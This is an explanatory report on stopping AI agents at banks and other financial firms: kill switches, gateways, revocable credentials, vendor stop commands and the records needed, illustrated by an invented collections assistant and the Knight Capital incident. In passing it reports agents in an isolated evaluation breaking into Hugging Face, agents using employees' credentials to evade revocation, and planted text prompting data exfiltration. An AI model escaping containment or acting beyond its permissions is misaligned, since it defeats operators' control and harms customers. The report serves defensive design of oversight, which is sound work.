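# Stopping AI systems in financial services: kill switches, vendor-hosted systems and the records that must be kept

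## The systems, who runs them, and what stopping can mean

Banks, insurers, brokers and lenders use artificial intelligence (AI) to score loan applicants, detect fraud, process insurance claims, answer customers and collect overdue debts. Each system is built around a model, a program that has learned from data how to turn an input into a prediction or text. The model only produces this output, and the software around it makes any change to a customer's account. That software acts most freely in an agent, an AI system that plans steps, such as changing an account or sending a message, and carries them out through software tools.

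The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, says in its consultation draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that most non-specialist firms cannot afford to train a large general-purpose model from scratch. FINOS, the Fintech Open Source Foundation, says in its *AI Governance Framework* (2026) that even running one takes specialised chips, so many institutions rely on outside companies to host and serve the model. A vendor-hosted system is an AI system that runs on computers the institution does not operate, and the vendor is the company that sells and hosts it.

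When such a system goes wrong, the institution wants a kill switch, a mechanism that lets a person or an automatic rule halt the system or cut off its power to act. Supervisors want one too, and US regulators now ask banks how they can shut down autonomous systems, as Khaleej Times reported in *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). But an institution's order to stop directly affects only the machines and permissions the institution controls.

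In an invented example, a bank uses a collections assistant, an agent that deals with customers who have fallen behind on their payments. A vendor hosts the assistant, and a second company runs the model it relies on. Each morning the bank loads a file of 2,000 customers. The assistant then changes 12 payment plans a minute through the bank's interface and sends 8 messages a minute through the vendor's messaging service. If someone at the bank sees that the new plans are wrong and orders a stop, the bank can close its interface at once. But the messaging service belongs to the vendor, which already has the list of customers, and the model runs at a company with which the bank may have no contract.

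### The layers and who controls them

The top layer is the business process, which in the invented example is the collection of overdue debts. The bank alone decides which customers enter it and who does the work if the software is unavailable. The next layer down is the bank's own application and data: the account records, the payment plans and the program that exports the morning file. The bank controls these too, except for the copy of the file already sent to the vendor.

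The next component is the connection between the firms, usually an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another) that requires credentials (keys or passwords by which a program identifies itself). Each firm controls its own end, so the bank can shut its end without asking anyone, but this affects only the traffic that passes through it.

The vendor's application holds the file, picks the next customer, gets a decision or a text from the model and calls the tools that act on it. The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS Open, divides the duties for this type of software. Under it, the customer configures the application and sets business rules, while the provider designs the application, its safety systems and the way it orders the steps. CoSAI also says that every autonomous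 agent must allow immediate human intervention. The application's developer builds the override, and the organisation using the application decides on the policy and the training. A bank can therefore have a good rule about when to stop its assistant and still depend on the vendor for the means to stop it.

The model provider comes next. It receives text from the vendor's application and returns text, and it can change the model, sometimes without telling anyone, or withdraw it. At the bottom, a cloud host supplies the machines. Shutting down machines there may not stop the system. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* explains that a service spread over several regions may route its traffic away from a disabled site, and that copies of a model may restart elsewhere. Financial firms ask for this redundancy so that their systems can survive a failure.

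CoSAI counts five layers and does not list the connection separately. The connection needs its own layer when the aim is to stop a system, because the institution can act there on its own even if it does not run the software.

How many of these layers an institution controls depends on how it obtained the system.

| Layer | Model run in-house | Model called over a connection | AI inside purchased software |
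|---|---|---|---|
| Business process | Institution | Institution | Institution |
| Institution's application and data | Institution | Institution, apart from the text it sends out | Institution, apart from copies the vendor holds |
| Connection between the firms | None, unless the institution rents its machines | Institution at one end, model provider at the other | Institution at one end, vendor at the other |
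| Vendor's application | None | None | Vendor |
| Model | Institution | Model provider | Vendor, or a model provider behind it |
| Cloud host | Institution, or a cloud company it hires | Model provider, or a cloud company it hires | Vendor or model provider, or a cloud company they hire |

An institution that runs a model on its own machines can shut the program down itself, even if it bought the model and knows little about how the model works. The FSB observes that banks use both their own and third-party models for credit scoring, and that either kind may run on the bank's premises or on an outside cloud.

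When an institution calls a provider's model remotely, the institution writes the surrounding application and keeps the task queue, the tools and the credentials. The model does no work for the institution unless the application sends it a request, and its output can affect an account only through that application. The institution can therefore stop nearly every part of the system that takes action, even though the model runs elsewhere.

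AI inside purchased software is a difficult case, and the invented collections assistant is an example. CoSAI lists no customer responsibility for the model layer of such products. The FSB describes banks with limited information about the vendor's training data, the model's details and what the vendor does with the bank's data. Vendors may also add AI after the bank has signed the contract, and a bank has no procedure for stopping a system it does not know it uses. The FSB reports that some large banks now read vendors' release notes to find new AI features that nobody at the bank has approved.

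The FSB's final guidance, published on 15 October 2026, warns that agents' actions and capabilities can also change over time, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts, in a passage quoted by PYMNTS in *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). New tools matter most for stopping an agent, because a firm's existing list of things to shut off becomes out of date if the vendor gives the assistant a second way to reach customers. The FSB also withdrew its earlier suggestion that firms treat AI agents as "synthetic employees", as CNA reported in *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

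### Five things called stopping

The FSB's June draft uses the term kill switch for anything from complete shutdown to a gradual handover from the machine to people. The Reserve Bank of India chose not to prescribe a uniform standard for kill switches in its final guidance, according to Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility*. Two banks can therefore each claim to have a kill switch and mean quite different things. A-Team Insight's list of practical controls helps to separate five actions that people commonly treat as one: suspending API access, revoking credentials, blocking tools, freezing task queues and disabling the model's endpoint. These controls differ in their reach, which is the set of components and actions that each one halts.

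*Refusing new requests* means that the system accepts no further customers, files or questions but continues with everything it has already accepted. This works well for a chatbot that handles one question at a time, but badly for the invented assistant, because a single file contains a whole day's work. At 8 messages a minute, the assistant takes 4 hours and 10 minutes to send one message to each of the 2,000 customers, so a bank that only declined to load another file could find messages still going out in the afternoon.

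*Withdrawing the power to act* leaves the model running but takes away its tools. The bank revokes the credentials that let the assistant change payment plans, and each attempted change then fails. An institution can revoke only the credentials it issued, so in the invented case this method stops the 12 plan changes a minute but none of the 8 messages. The bank must also know which credentials the agent is using. *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, in Hindustan Times, reports that banks are studying how to detect an agent that has begun to use a human employee's credentials. Such an agent would keep working after the bank had revoked the agent's own credentials.

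*Halting work in flight* means stopping tasks that the system has already started or queued. A-Team Insight notes that cutting off the computing power may prevent the model's next response while actions already under way continue, because the agent may have launched jobs or passed instructions to other services. Somebody has to find those jobs, so US banks want their kill switches to identify any processes that an agent created, Hindustan Times reports. A halt can also leave a task half finished. Suppose every plan change in the invented example should come with a message, and after an hour the assistant has made 720 changes and sent 480 messages. Halting everything then would leave at least 240 customers with a new payment plan that nobody has told them about.

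*Disabling the model for this customer* means that the vendor or the model provider cuts off one institution and keeps serving the rest. This is simple when the institution calls the model over a connection, because it has its own account with the provider. It is harder when the model sits behind purchased software, because the provider's customer is then the vendor. Unless the vendor keeps each client's traffic separate, the provider cannot cut off one bank without cutting off all the vendor's clients. The effect may also be smaller than the bank expects. Messages the model has already written can still go out, and CoSAI describes applications that draw on several companies' models, where losing one may only shift the work to another.

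*Disabling the model for everyone* has the widest reach and needs the fewest people to agree. The provider withdraws the model, or a government orders it to. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 would require major developers to keep the ability to shut their models down. The research firm Gartner advises companies to design processes that can continue if a vendor is forced offline. When a model is disabled for everyone, institutions whose systems were working properly also lose access to it. A-Team Insight notes that an order to shut down a data centre may also interrupt unrelated trading systems, settlement and compliance archives in the same building.

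### What a stop cannot take back

Stopping a system in any of these ways prevents its next step but doesn't reverse earlier ones, whose results are already in ledgers, at other banks and on customers' phones. "There's really no undo button on a wire transfer," Danny Lohrfink, cofounder of Wealth.com, told The Daily Upside for *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access*.

The invented assistant does not wire money, and its plan changes look easier to reverse than a wire transfer, since the bank can restore the old terms if it kept them. Staff must still find the affected customers, decide what each plan should have been, and deal with those who have already paid or rearranged their finances under the new terms. The messages are harder to repair, because neither sending a correction nor turning the assistant off withdraws the original message, which may bind the bank. CoSAI cites a Canadian case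 in which an airline had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot misstated the airline's bereavement policy.

Every ten minutes between the first wrong plan and an effective stop adds 120 plan changes and 80 messages that the bank's staff must sort out. Part of that delay is organizational, since few banks can say who has the authority to stop a faulty system, as Duffus and May argue in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank’s AI?* (2026).

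### Four positions on where the stop should sit

Some would have the institution put the stop at its own boundary, where it can cut the system off from data, accounts and networks without anybody's help. Others say the stop must reach into the vendor's systems, because much of the work runs there. In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, Elaine Duffus urges banks to press their vendors for kill switches. A third group would give the power to stop systems to the model provider, the market or the state, since agents at many firms may react alike to the same trigger. That danger led Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, to raise the possibility of market-wide trading halts, as Computer Weekly reported in *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Advocates of staged limits and fallbacks distrust the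 single switch, because the worst failure may be a model that drifts and makes slightly wrong decisions for months. Meghji, in *The Kill Switch Is the Smoke Alarm, Not the Fire Code*, classes this as a failure of monitoring.

All four ways of stopping a system depend on records. A bank that closes its own interface needs a log to show which plan changes went through before the interface closed. If the vendor carries out the stop, the vendor's log is the evidence of when the messages ended. An authority that orders institutions to turn off a model needs to know which ones were using it and whether they complied. Staged limits need records earliest, because a cap on plan changes per hour works only if the changes are counted. In the invented example, the bank can list the customers whose plans changed, but only the vendor can list those who received a message.

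## The case for stopping the system at the institution's own boundary

A boundary stop takes effect at the institution's own connections to an AI system. Supporters argue that an institution can rely only on a stop it operates itself, and that the stop should be placed at the points the system must go through to reach money, data or customers.

People can stop the system at the institution's own boundary without knowing why the new payment plans are wrong, which version of the model produced them or where the model runs. They also don't have to persuade the vendor that anything is wrong. A vendor may want to investigate before it halts a product that other clients are using, and in the invented example 12 more plans would change during each minute of that discussion.

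Electronic trading tested the idea years before banks had AI agents. Trading programs send orders faster than anybody can read them, and a completed trade involves a second party, so a firm usually can't cancel a mistaken trade alone.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital Americas was a New Jersey broker that accounted for about ten percent of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs flooded the market with unintended orders. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, reconstructed that morning's events in an enforcement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

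The program, a router called SMARS, received "parent" orders from the rest of Knight's trading system and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges. Knight had written new code for SMARS so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened that day. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting in an order) that had once switched on an older function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had not deleted it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and it never tested whether Power Peg still worked.

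Knight began installing the new code on 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight SMARS servers. No colleague checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. On 1 August seven servers processed the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already full. In about 45 minutes SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had mistakenly sold about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million, an average of a little over $10 million for each minute that SMARS kept running.

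Knight owned the router and the servers, so it did not need a vendor to stop them. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw positions growing in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to anything that could block an order. Their monitoring tool showed no limits and raised no alerts. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its reports less accurate.

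The technology staff looked for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers as well, which made the problem worse. This is the part of the story that best supports a boundary stop, because a repair required a correct diagnosis and the staff had misdiagnosed the fault, whereas disconnecting SMARS from the exchanges would have worked whichever server was at fault. But the SEC found that Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

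Most of Knight's controls were also in the wrong place. The customer interface and the order management system both checked orders on their way to SMARS, but very little checked what came out. Even a simple comparison would have shown 212 orders entering the router and millions leaving it. Knight did have an automatic shutdown for certain strategies of one trading group. It had also received a warning in October 2011, when a different desk mistakenly used test data to quote live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that desk's system but didn't ask whether it could block erroneous orders from any system, whatever the cause, as a control at the exit does.

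Knight's failure is limited evidence for a boundary stop. The SEC also found that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the event, so Knight needed better change control at least as much as it needed a better stop. And because Knight ran everything itself, its failure can't show whether a boundary stop works better than a stop at a vendor. It does show that a firm can own every part of a system and still fail to stop it in time if nobody has put a control where orders leave the firm and decided beforehand when to use it.

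### Direct and exclusive control

The SEC found that Knight had broken the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the agency adopted in November 2010. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

The rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers do so under the broker's identifier. Some brokers had let customers send orders straight to the exchange without any checks, a practice known as "naked" access. FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, says on its *Market Access* guidance page that the rule has effectively prohibited this practice because brokers must now apply their controls before the trade.

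The rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires those controls to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and orders that look like duplicates, as most of the orders SMARS sent did. Paragraph (d) requires the controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The SEC's adopting release, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), allows only limited exceptions.

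SEC staff explained the test in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which gives the staff's views and does not bind the Commission. A broker may use risk tools built by an exchange or another outside company, as long as the broker alone controls them. It must investigate whether the tools work and can't rely on the provider's word alone. It must be able to monitor the controls directly, and nobody else may adjust them during the day. The staff would not let a broker hand control even to a sister company. The broker may assign only certain regulatory checks, by written contract, to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final customer better. The first broker always keeps control of the financial limits and remains responsible for the whole system.

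Under this test, an outside company can write the software, but only the firm responsible for the orders may change its settings. The rule doesn't apply to a bank's collections assistant, but a bank could adopt the same test voluntarily and still buy its stopping equipment from a supplier. A stop button on the vendor's administration page would fail the test if the vendor's staff could override it or switch the system back on. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists questions for brokers that would also suit a bank, including how the firm keeps direct and exclusive control of its limits and whether it tests its controls.

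European law also requires firms to be able to cancel orders that have already left their systems. Article 12 of the European Union's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm, calls this a "kill functionality". As an emergency measure, the firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues to which it is connected. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order, since otherwise it could only cancel everything. Cancellation still depends on the exchange's machines processing the firm's message, and it cannot undo a completed trade.

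Trading orders suit this kind of control unusually well because a program can compare each order's price and quantity with a limit, and every order has to enter through a trading venue. The invented assistant's plan changes are similar, since each one specifies an account, a monthly amount and a number of months. A program could reject an amount outside the permitted range or detect that the assistant had changed one customer's plan twice. The assistant's messages to customers are free text, which a program can count or hold back more easily than it can assess. A bank also has many places where an agent might act, so it must first create a single exit for those actions, which a broker already has in the stock exchange.

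### Building the boundary for an agent

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes how a company might control an agent's actions from outside the model, using five layers of control called planes. The "reasoning plane" is a program that applies written rules to decide whether an agent may take a proposed action, and it always gives the same answer for the same inputs. The other four planes carry out the decision with equipment that most large companies already have. The network plane opens or blocks connections, the identity plane issues credentials, the endpoint plane checks the machine or software environment in which the action will run, and the data plane limits which records the agent can reach.

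A bank that wants a boundary stop can begin with a gateway, a server of its own that receives every request from an AI system and passes on the ones it permits. The invented assistant would send each plan change to the gateway, which would forward it to the account system. Without a gateway, staff ordering a stop must separately block the assistant's access to the account system, the customer database and anything else it can reach. They need a complete list of these systems, but such lists tend to be out of date. Knight's compliance staff began describing the firm's market-access systems in 2011 but didn't add one market-making desk until July 2012, after it had made erroneous trades. With a gateway, a system that nobody has registered can't connect, so staff can see that it was left out.

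Each agent then needs an identity of its own. If the assistant signs in with the same account as a program that posts customers' payments, disabling the account stops both, and staff will hesitate to do it. Identity becomes harder to manage when one agent hands work to another. Tallam points out that common login methods keep only one member of the chain, often the most recent caller, and so lose the information about who authorised the work. In Tallam's design every request carries the whole chain, and the agent's power is the overlap of the permissions along it:

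K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

Here K₀ is the set of permissions held by the person or department that started the task, and Kₙ is the set held by the agent now acting. Suppose the invented bank's collections department may read accounts, change plans and write off debts, while the assistant may only read accounts and change plans. If the assistant passes a calculation to a helper program that may only read accounts, the only permission in all three sets is reading accounts. The helper therefore cannot change a plan, even if somebody has tampered with the helper. In a bank workflow that Tallam describes, an agent acts for a service representative who acts for a customer, and the same rule keeps the agent out of every other customer's account.

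The third part is a credential that the bank can revoke. Tallam's design gives every permission an expiry time, and an agent can never pass on a permission for longer than it holds it. A bank that plans to rely on this in an emergency should know that revoking a department's permission doesn't remove it from tasks already under way, because the chain records the permissions each member held when it delegated the work. To stop those tasks, the bank must wait for the permission to expire or use the reasoning plane to intervene. The plane can pause a task or "narrow" it, which removes one of its permissions and requires the identity plane to issue weaker credentials.

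The switch can be a simple setting on the gateway, on or off for each agent, which the gateway reads before every action. A check only when the agent signs in each morning would miss a stop ordered an hour later. The gateway must also refuse the action if it can't read the setting, which engineers call failing closed. Tallam makes this the default: if a plane that must approve an action can't carry out its part, the action doesn't go ahead. But a fault in the gateway then halts AI systems that were working correctly, so the institution needs a way to carry on without them.

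Next, the bank has to close the other routes, because the gateway can't stop an assistant that can still reach the account system through an old connection or a test server. The bank's firewalls should block all traffic from AI systems that doesn't go through the gateway, and the account system should accept the assistant's plan changes only when the gateway has forwarded them.

If the bank can't undo an action, a person needs to approve it beforehand, because stopping the system afterwards won't reverse it. Tallam puts completed payments in this category and requires a person to approve each transfer the agent prepares, just as banks customarily have one employee enter a payment and another release it. An agent might get the same result without approval, for example by splitting a large refund into several credits below the approval limit, so Tallam requires approval for any payout, whatever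 tool the agent uses. The invented bank would have the same problem if it required approval only for write-offs, because a payment plan with instalments of one cent a month has almost the same effect.

Approval works badly for frequent actions. A sent message is as irreversible as a payment, and the hypothetical assistant sends 8 a minute, so a single reviewer would have 7.5 seconds for each. Tallam acknowledges that people who receive too many requests with too little context will approve them without reading. A bank could approve a fixed text once and let the assistant fill in names and amounts, but it would lose much of the flexibility it bought the assistant for.

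### How an access token can delay the stop

In many systems, revoking a program's credential does not end its access immediately. When a program signs in, a login server typically gives it an access token, a signed piece of data with an expiry time, which the program attaches to every request. The interface that receives the request can verify the signature and expiry time without contacting the login server. This is fast and works even when the login server is down, but the interface does not check whether someone has cancelled the program's access, so it accepts the token until it expires.

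Suppose the invented bank's login server gives the assistant a 60-minute token at 10:00, and staff disable the assistant's account at 10:01. The login server issues no more tokens, and the administrator's screen shows the account as disabled, but the interface keeps accepting the old token until 11:00. At 12 plan changes a minute, the assistant can change another 708 plans after the bank believes it has stopped the assistant. The delay is longest, at a full hour, when the server issues the token at the moment of the stop.

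Shortening the token's life shortens the delay in proportion. The figures below are for the invented example and assume that the assistant has enough customers left to keep working. The average applies if the stop comes at a random moment in the token's life.

| Token in the invented example | Longest delay | Most plan changes after the stop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid for 60 minutes, never rechecked | 60 minutes | 720 | 360 |
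| Valid for 15 minutes, never rechecked | 15 minutes | 180 | 90 |
| Valid for 5 minutes, never rechecked | 5 minutes | 60 | 30 |
| Rechecked at every request | Almost none | Only changes already in progress | Only changes already in progress |

Shorter-lived tokens make the assistant sign in more often, so an outage at the login server halts it sooner. Rechecking each token removes nearly all the delay but adds work to every request. A gateway is less burdensome, because it can leave the tokens unchanged and check its own switch before forwarding each request. The bank still has to make sure that the account system rejects valid tokens from any program that bypasses the gateway. It should also measure the delay in a drill by revoking the assistant's access and timing how long changes continue to get through.

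### A switch that works without the model or the vendor

Tallam's design controls what an agent is able to do, whatever the model produces. If hostile text causes the model to try to send confidential data outside the company, the request fails because the agent lacks the permission. A stop should also be enforced outside the model, because it has to work even when the model is malfunctioning badly. An instruction to stop is less reliable because the model would process it as one more piece of text, along with customer records and messages that may contain errors or text planted by an attacker. The model may also be in the middle of a task when the instruction arrives, or may misinterpret it.

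A bank is most likely to need a kill switch when something has gone wrong at the vendor, such as a faulty update or an intrusion, and the same problem may disable the vendor's control panel. The vendor's support staff will also be busy with other clients. Knight had a smaller version of this problem, because the flood of trades that staff needed to see also slowed their monitoring tool. A boundary switch should therefore run on separate machines, with its own sign-in, and the bank should test it with the connection to the vendor cut.

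The same care applies to a gateway the bank rents. Many companies sell gateways as online services, which can put the switch back on another company's computers. The SEC staff's answers on outside tools are a useful guide, and under them the bank would need sole control of the settings and its own evidence that they take effect. The SEC staff also warned that brokers using separate control systems for different markets must coordinate them. A bank with several gateways has a similar problem, because an agent stopped at one may keep working through another.

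### What Tallam tested

Nobody has shown that the five-plane design works in production. Tallam acknowledges that the paper reports no measurements of a deployed system. The paper does report small tests of the program that makes the decisions, using a simulated agent and simulated planes.

Tallam tested the program on 5,000 randomly generated chains of delegation, each up to six steps long, and it calculated the correct overlap of permissions in every one. It also rejected all 5,000 attempts to pass on a permission that the giver didn't hold. With 32 rules to apply, the program took between 5 and 15 millionths of a second on average to make a decision, while an agent's action usually takes between a tenth of a second and several seconds. Tallam also replayed some of the attacks that the paper describes. When the simulated agent read a confidential document and then tried to send a message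 outside the company, the program took away its permission to send.

These results show that the program follows its specification and that checking every action needn't slow an agent down noticeably. However, the timings leave out the four planes that carry out the decision, and according to Tallam, issuing a credential alone takes tens of milliseconds. The tests are also weak evidence of how well a stop would work in an emergency at a bank. A stop there is more likely to fail because of a forgotten connection or a long-lived token than because a program calculated an overlap wrongly, and a simulation contains only the connections its designer put in.

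There is somewhat better evidence on how much such restrictions reduce an agent's usefulness. Tallam cites CaMeL, a 2025 defence that uses permissions to control where an agent may send data. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, an agent completed 77 percent with CaMeL and 84 percent without it. The loss is modest, but CaMeL works inside a single agent's software, which a bank cannot access when it buys a vendor-hosted system.

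This lack of access also limits how much of Tallam's design a bank could use. The design has seven points at which the reasoning plane can intervene, from when the agent forms a plan to when the system records the result. To use them all, the bank needs connections inside the software that runs the agent. Nearly all such software allows a check when the agent calls a tool, but few products allow one when the agent forms its plan. With a vendor-hosted assistant, the bank's gateway receives only the finished request and perhaps the reply. Tallam would give a score of one out of seven to a system that can intervene only at the tool call, and says that such a system gets only a fraction of the design's protection. For stopping an agent, though, the tool call matters most, because it is the last point at which a refusal leaves nothing to repair. The bank does lose early warning, because it can't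 see a harmful plan until the first step reaches its gateway.

### Getting past the boundary, or around it

One objection is that a capable agent may break through the institution's boundary. The research organisation METR reported in August 2026 that agents OpenAI was running in a supposedly isolated security evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. A bank that relies on its gateway to stop an agent assumes that its own barriers will hold better than OpenAI's did.

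Supporters of the boundary can answer that a vendor-hosted agent is outside the bank from the start, so the bank is trying to refuse its requests at a point the bank controls, not to confine it. An agent that escapes from the vendor's environment still needs valid credentials to change a payment plan. Banks already defend their account systems against outsiders who steal passwords or exploit faulty software, and the same measures work against an agent: short-lived credentials, few open connections and prompt repairs.

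The answer holds only if the gateway itself is safe. Tallam makes the same assumption and leaves an attack on the reasoning plane out of the main analysis, but concedes that a successful one would be catastrophic because whoever controls that plane controls every decision. The proposed safeguard is a protected record in which an investigator could later find decisions that don't match the rules, which would help after an incident but not stop one. Putting every check in one place makes the system simple to stop but also gives an attacker a single target, so the bank needs a cruder stop behind the gateway, such as disconnecting the account system from all outside traffic. Staff would need authority to use it even though it would interrupt other services.

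The gateway's switch would also fail to stop an agent using an employee's credentials, the case US banks are already studying. The bank can require staff to make plan changes from its own devices, and it can disable the employee's account as soon as the pattern of changes looks wrong. At 12 changes a minute, the pattern should be easy to see, because no employee works that fast. An agent that slowed to a human pace would be much harder to notice.

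The messages in the invented example never pass through the bank's boundary, so the bank's switch can't halt them. A supporter of the boundary stop would reply that the bank chose this arrangement when it handed over 2,000 names at once. The bank could instead let the assistant fetch one customer at a time through the gateway and require every message to leave through the bank's own messaging service. The same switch would then halt both the plan changes and the messages, and the vendor would hold details only of the customers it had already handled. The bank would have to build and run more of the system itself, and the vendor would have to sell the product in that form.

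## The case for a stop that reaches into the vendor's systems

The invented bank can't halt the messages by itself unless the vendor agrees to rebuild its product in that way. Supporters of a second position conclude that an institution also needs a command that halts the vendor's software, and a contract that obliges the vendor to obey it.

Suppose the hypothetical assistant starts work at 9:00 and the bank closes its interface at 10:00. Plan changes stop immediately, with 720 already made. The bank then contacts the vendor, which halts the messages at noon. In those two hours the assistant sends another 960 messages. If it works through the file in order, the first 240 go to customers whose plans changed before 10:00 but who hadn't yet been told. The other 720 go to customers whose plans the bank has refused to change. Unless the vendor's software checks that the bank accepted each change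 before writing the message, these customers will read about payment plans that don't exist, and some may pay the wrong amount. The bank's stop has prevented wrong plans but has also created a mismatch between the messages and the accounts.

Collections is a bad place for such a mistake. Duffus and May, who work for Wolters Kluwer, report that the 230 US bankers the company surveyed ranked collections as the function where AI poses the greatest risk of harm to customers, about 10 points ahead of credit and underwriting. The survey records bankers' opinions, and Wolters Kluwer sells compliance services, so it is weak evidence of how often harm occurs. Duffus and May's explanation is more persuasive: people in debt have the least protection and are often in distress when the AI contacts them.

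### What keeps running after the boundary closes

At 10:00 in the invented example, 1,280 customers are still waiting in the vendor's queue for a new plan. The vendor's software receives the bank's refusals as errors, and software often treats an error as temporary and retries later. If it does so here, a boundary stop only postpones the 1,280 changes, which will go through as soon as the bank reopens its interface unless somebody clears the queue first.

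Scheduled jobs cause a similar problem the next day. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, business customers can set an agent to run at regular times or let an internal workflow or support tool start it. Such an agent can begin work on the vendor's machines without anyone at the bank asking for it that day. To stop it for good, staff have to find its schedule and every program that can trigger it.

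The vendor also keeps data. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* lists the information an agent may draw on, including attached files, connected applications, documents the agent has produced and, if the customer has turned it on, a memory of earlier work. A bank that disconnects its account system removes one connected application but leaves the agent's other sources in place. In the invented example, the messages require only the morning file from the bank.

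The vendor may also use other companies, such as a model provider. If the vendor has sent the provider several hundred requests for message texts, the provider will keep writing the messages after the bank closes its interface. The bank can't cancel the requests because they came from the vendor's account.

Sometimes a bank can't turn off the AI without turning off the rest of the product. In *Building AI for the Financial Sector*, a paper for technology vendors, the Association for Financial Markets in Europe and several global banks complain of "all-or-nothing" releases, which combine AI features with unrelated changes. If a collections product were released this way, a bank that stopped the AI would also lose the case files and reports its staff need to repair the damage the AI had done.

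A switch can also cover less than its name suggests. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, has agents called Researcher and Analyst that help users with research and data. As Microsoft told customers in *Decoupling admin controls for agents on/off from Researcher and Analyst* (2025), it began a change in December 2025 that kept both agents available to every licensed user even when an administrator had disabled Copilot agents in the settings. An administrator can still block each one separately, but has to know that the general setting doesn't cover them.

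### What customers can switch off on three platforms

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all give business customers some means of stopping AI work. Their official documentation shows that these controls are often better at blocking new work than at stopping work that has already begun.

Microsoft's sign-in service, Entra, can give each agent its own identity. According to *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, in the edition for Microsoft's Chinese cloud service, an administrator can disable a single agent, disable the template behind a group of agents, or set a policy that refuses access tokens to all agent identities. Microsoft warns that running agents "might begin to fail" and that some of its products may fall back on ordinary program identities, which have weaker tracking. Agents built with earlier versions of its tools may have no agent identity, so a policy aimed at agent identities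 would miss them.

All of these controls act on new tokens. Microsoft doesn't explain in those instructions what happens to a token that an agent already holds, so a bank would have to test whether the agent keeps working until its token expires. Microsoft also recommends trying each policy in "report-only" mode, which shows the likely effect without blocking anything, and its steps end with the policy saved in that mode. Staff who first opened the instructions during an emergency and did only what the steps describe would not block any agents.

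A second Microsoft control, in the Microsoft 365 administration pages, lets a customer block an agent for the whole organisation. Its reach depends on the tool used to build the agent. Microsoft says that blocking an agent made with Copilot Studio affects Copilot Chat, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft products, while blocking one made with SharePoint or Microsoft Foundry affects only Copilot Chat. Administrators can also delete some agents, but deletion is permanent and removes the agent's files, which investigators may want, so blocking is the better first step in an incident.

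According to OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*, customers can suspend the agents they have built in ChatGPT and choose which tools and actions each group of users may connect. Administrators can also retrieve each agent's configuration, updates and runs through a separate interface. A bank that suspended an agent would need the list of runs to find out what the agent was doing at the time.

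Customers can send OpenAI or Anthropic a large job as a batch, a set of requests that the provider works through in the background. According to OpenAI's *Cancel batch*, a batch can remain in a "cancelling" state for up to 10 minutes after the customer cancels it, and the customer can still collect any finished results. Those results could still go out if other software sends whatever text it finds in them. In the invented example, the vendor could cancel a batch of messages and still send the ones the model had finished.

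Anthropic's *Cancel a Message Batch* is more explicit about the limits. A customer may cancel a batch at any time before processing ends, but the system may complete requests that it can't interrupt, so a cancellation may cancel nothing. Anthropic's reply gives the number of requests that succeeded, failed, expired, were cancelled or were still processing. The customer can then check the individual results to see which requests fell into each group.

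When a bank asks for a stop, a vendor can use these controls to suspend an agent, cut off its tools, cancel its batches and get a count of what the cancellation missed. The vendor still has to connect the controls to a single command from the bank.

### A stop command for one customer

The command can be a short digital message from the bank to an address that the vendor reserves for stops. It includes the bank's name, the service, the time and the bank's digital signature, which the vendor's software uses to confirm the sender. The software then acts on the command without requiring a reason. The vendor keeps a list of the people and programs at the bank that may issue the command, since a thief who obtained the signing key could halt the bank's collections. Sending the command twice should do no harm, because staff under pressure will send it again.

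When the stop command arrives, the vendor's software marks the bank as stopped. Each program that takes tasks from a queue checks for this marker before starting the next task, and leaves the bank's tasks in the queue. Keeping the tasks is safer than deleting them, because the bank can examine what the assistant was about to do. The scheduler and any program that retries failed tasks also check the marker before they start. The messaging service has to check again immediately before it sends each message, since the text may have been ready for an hour.

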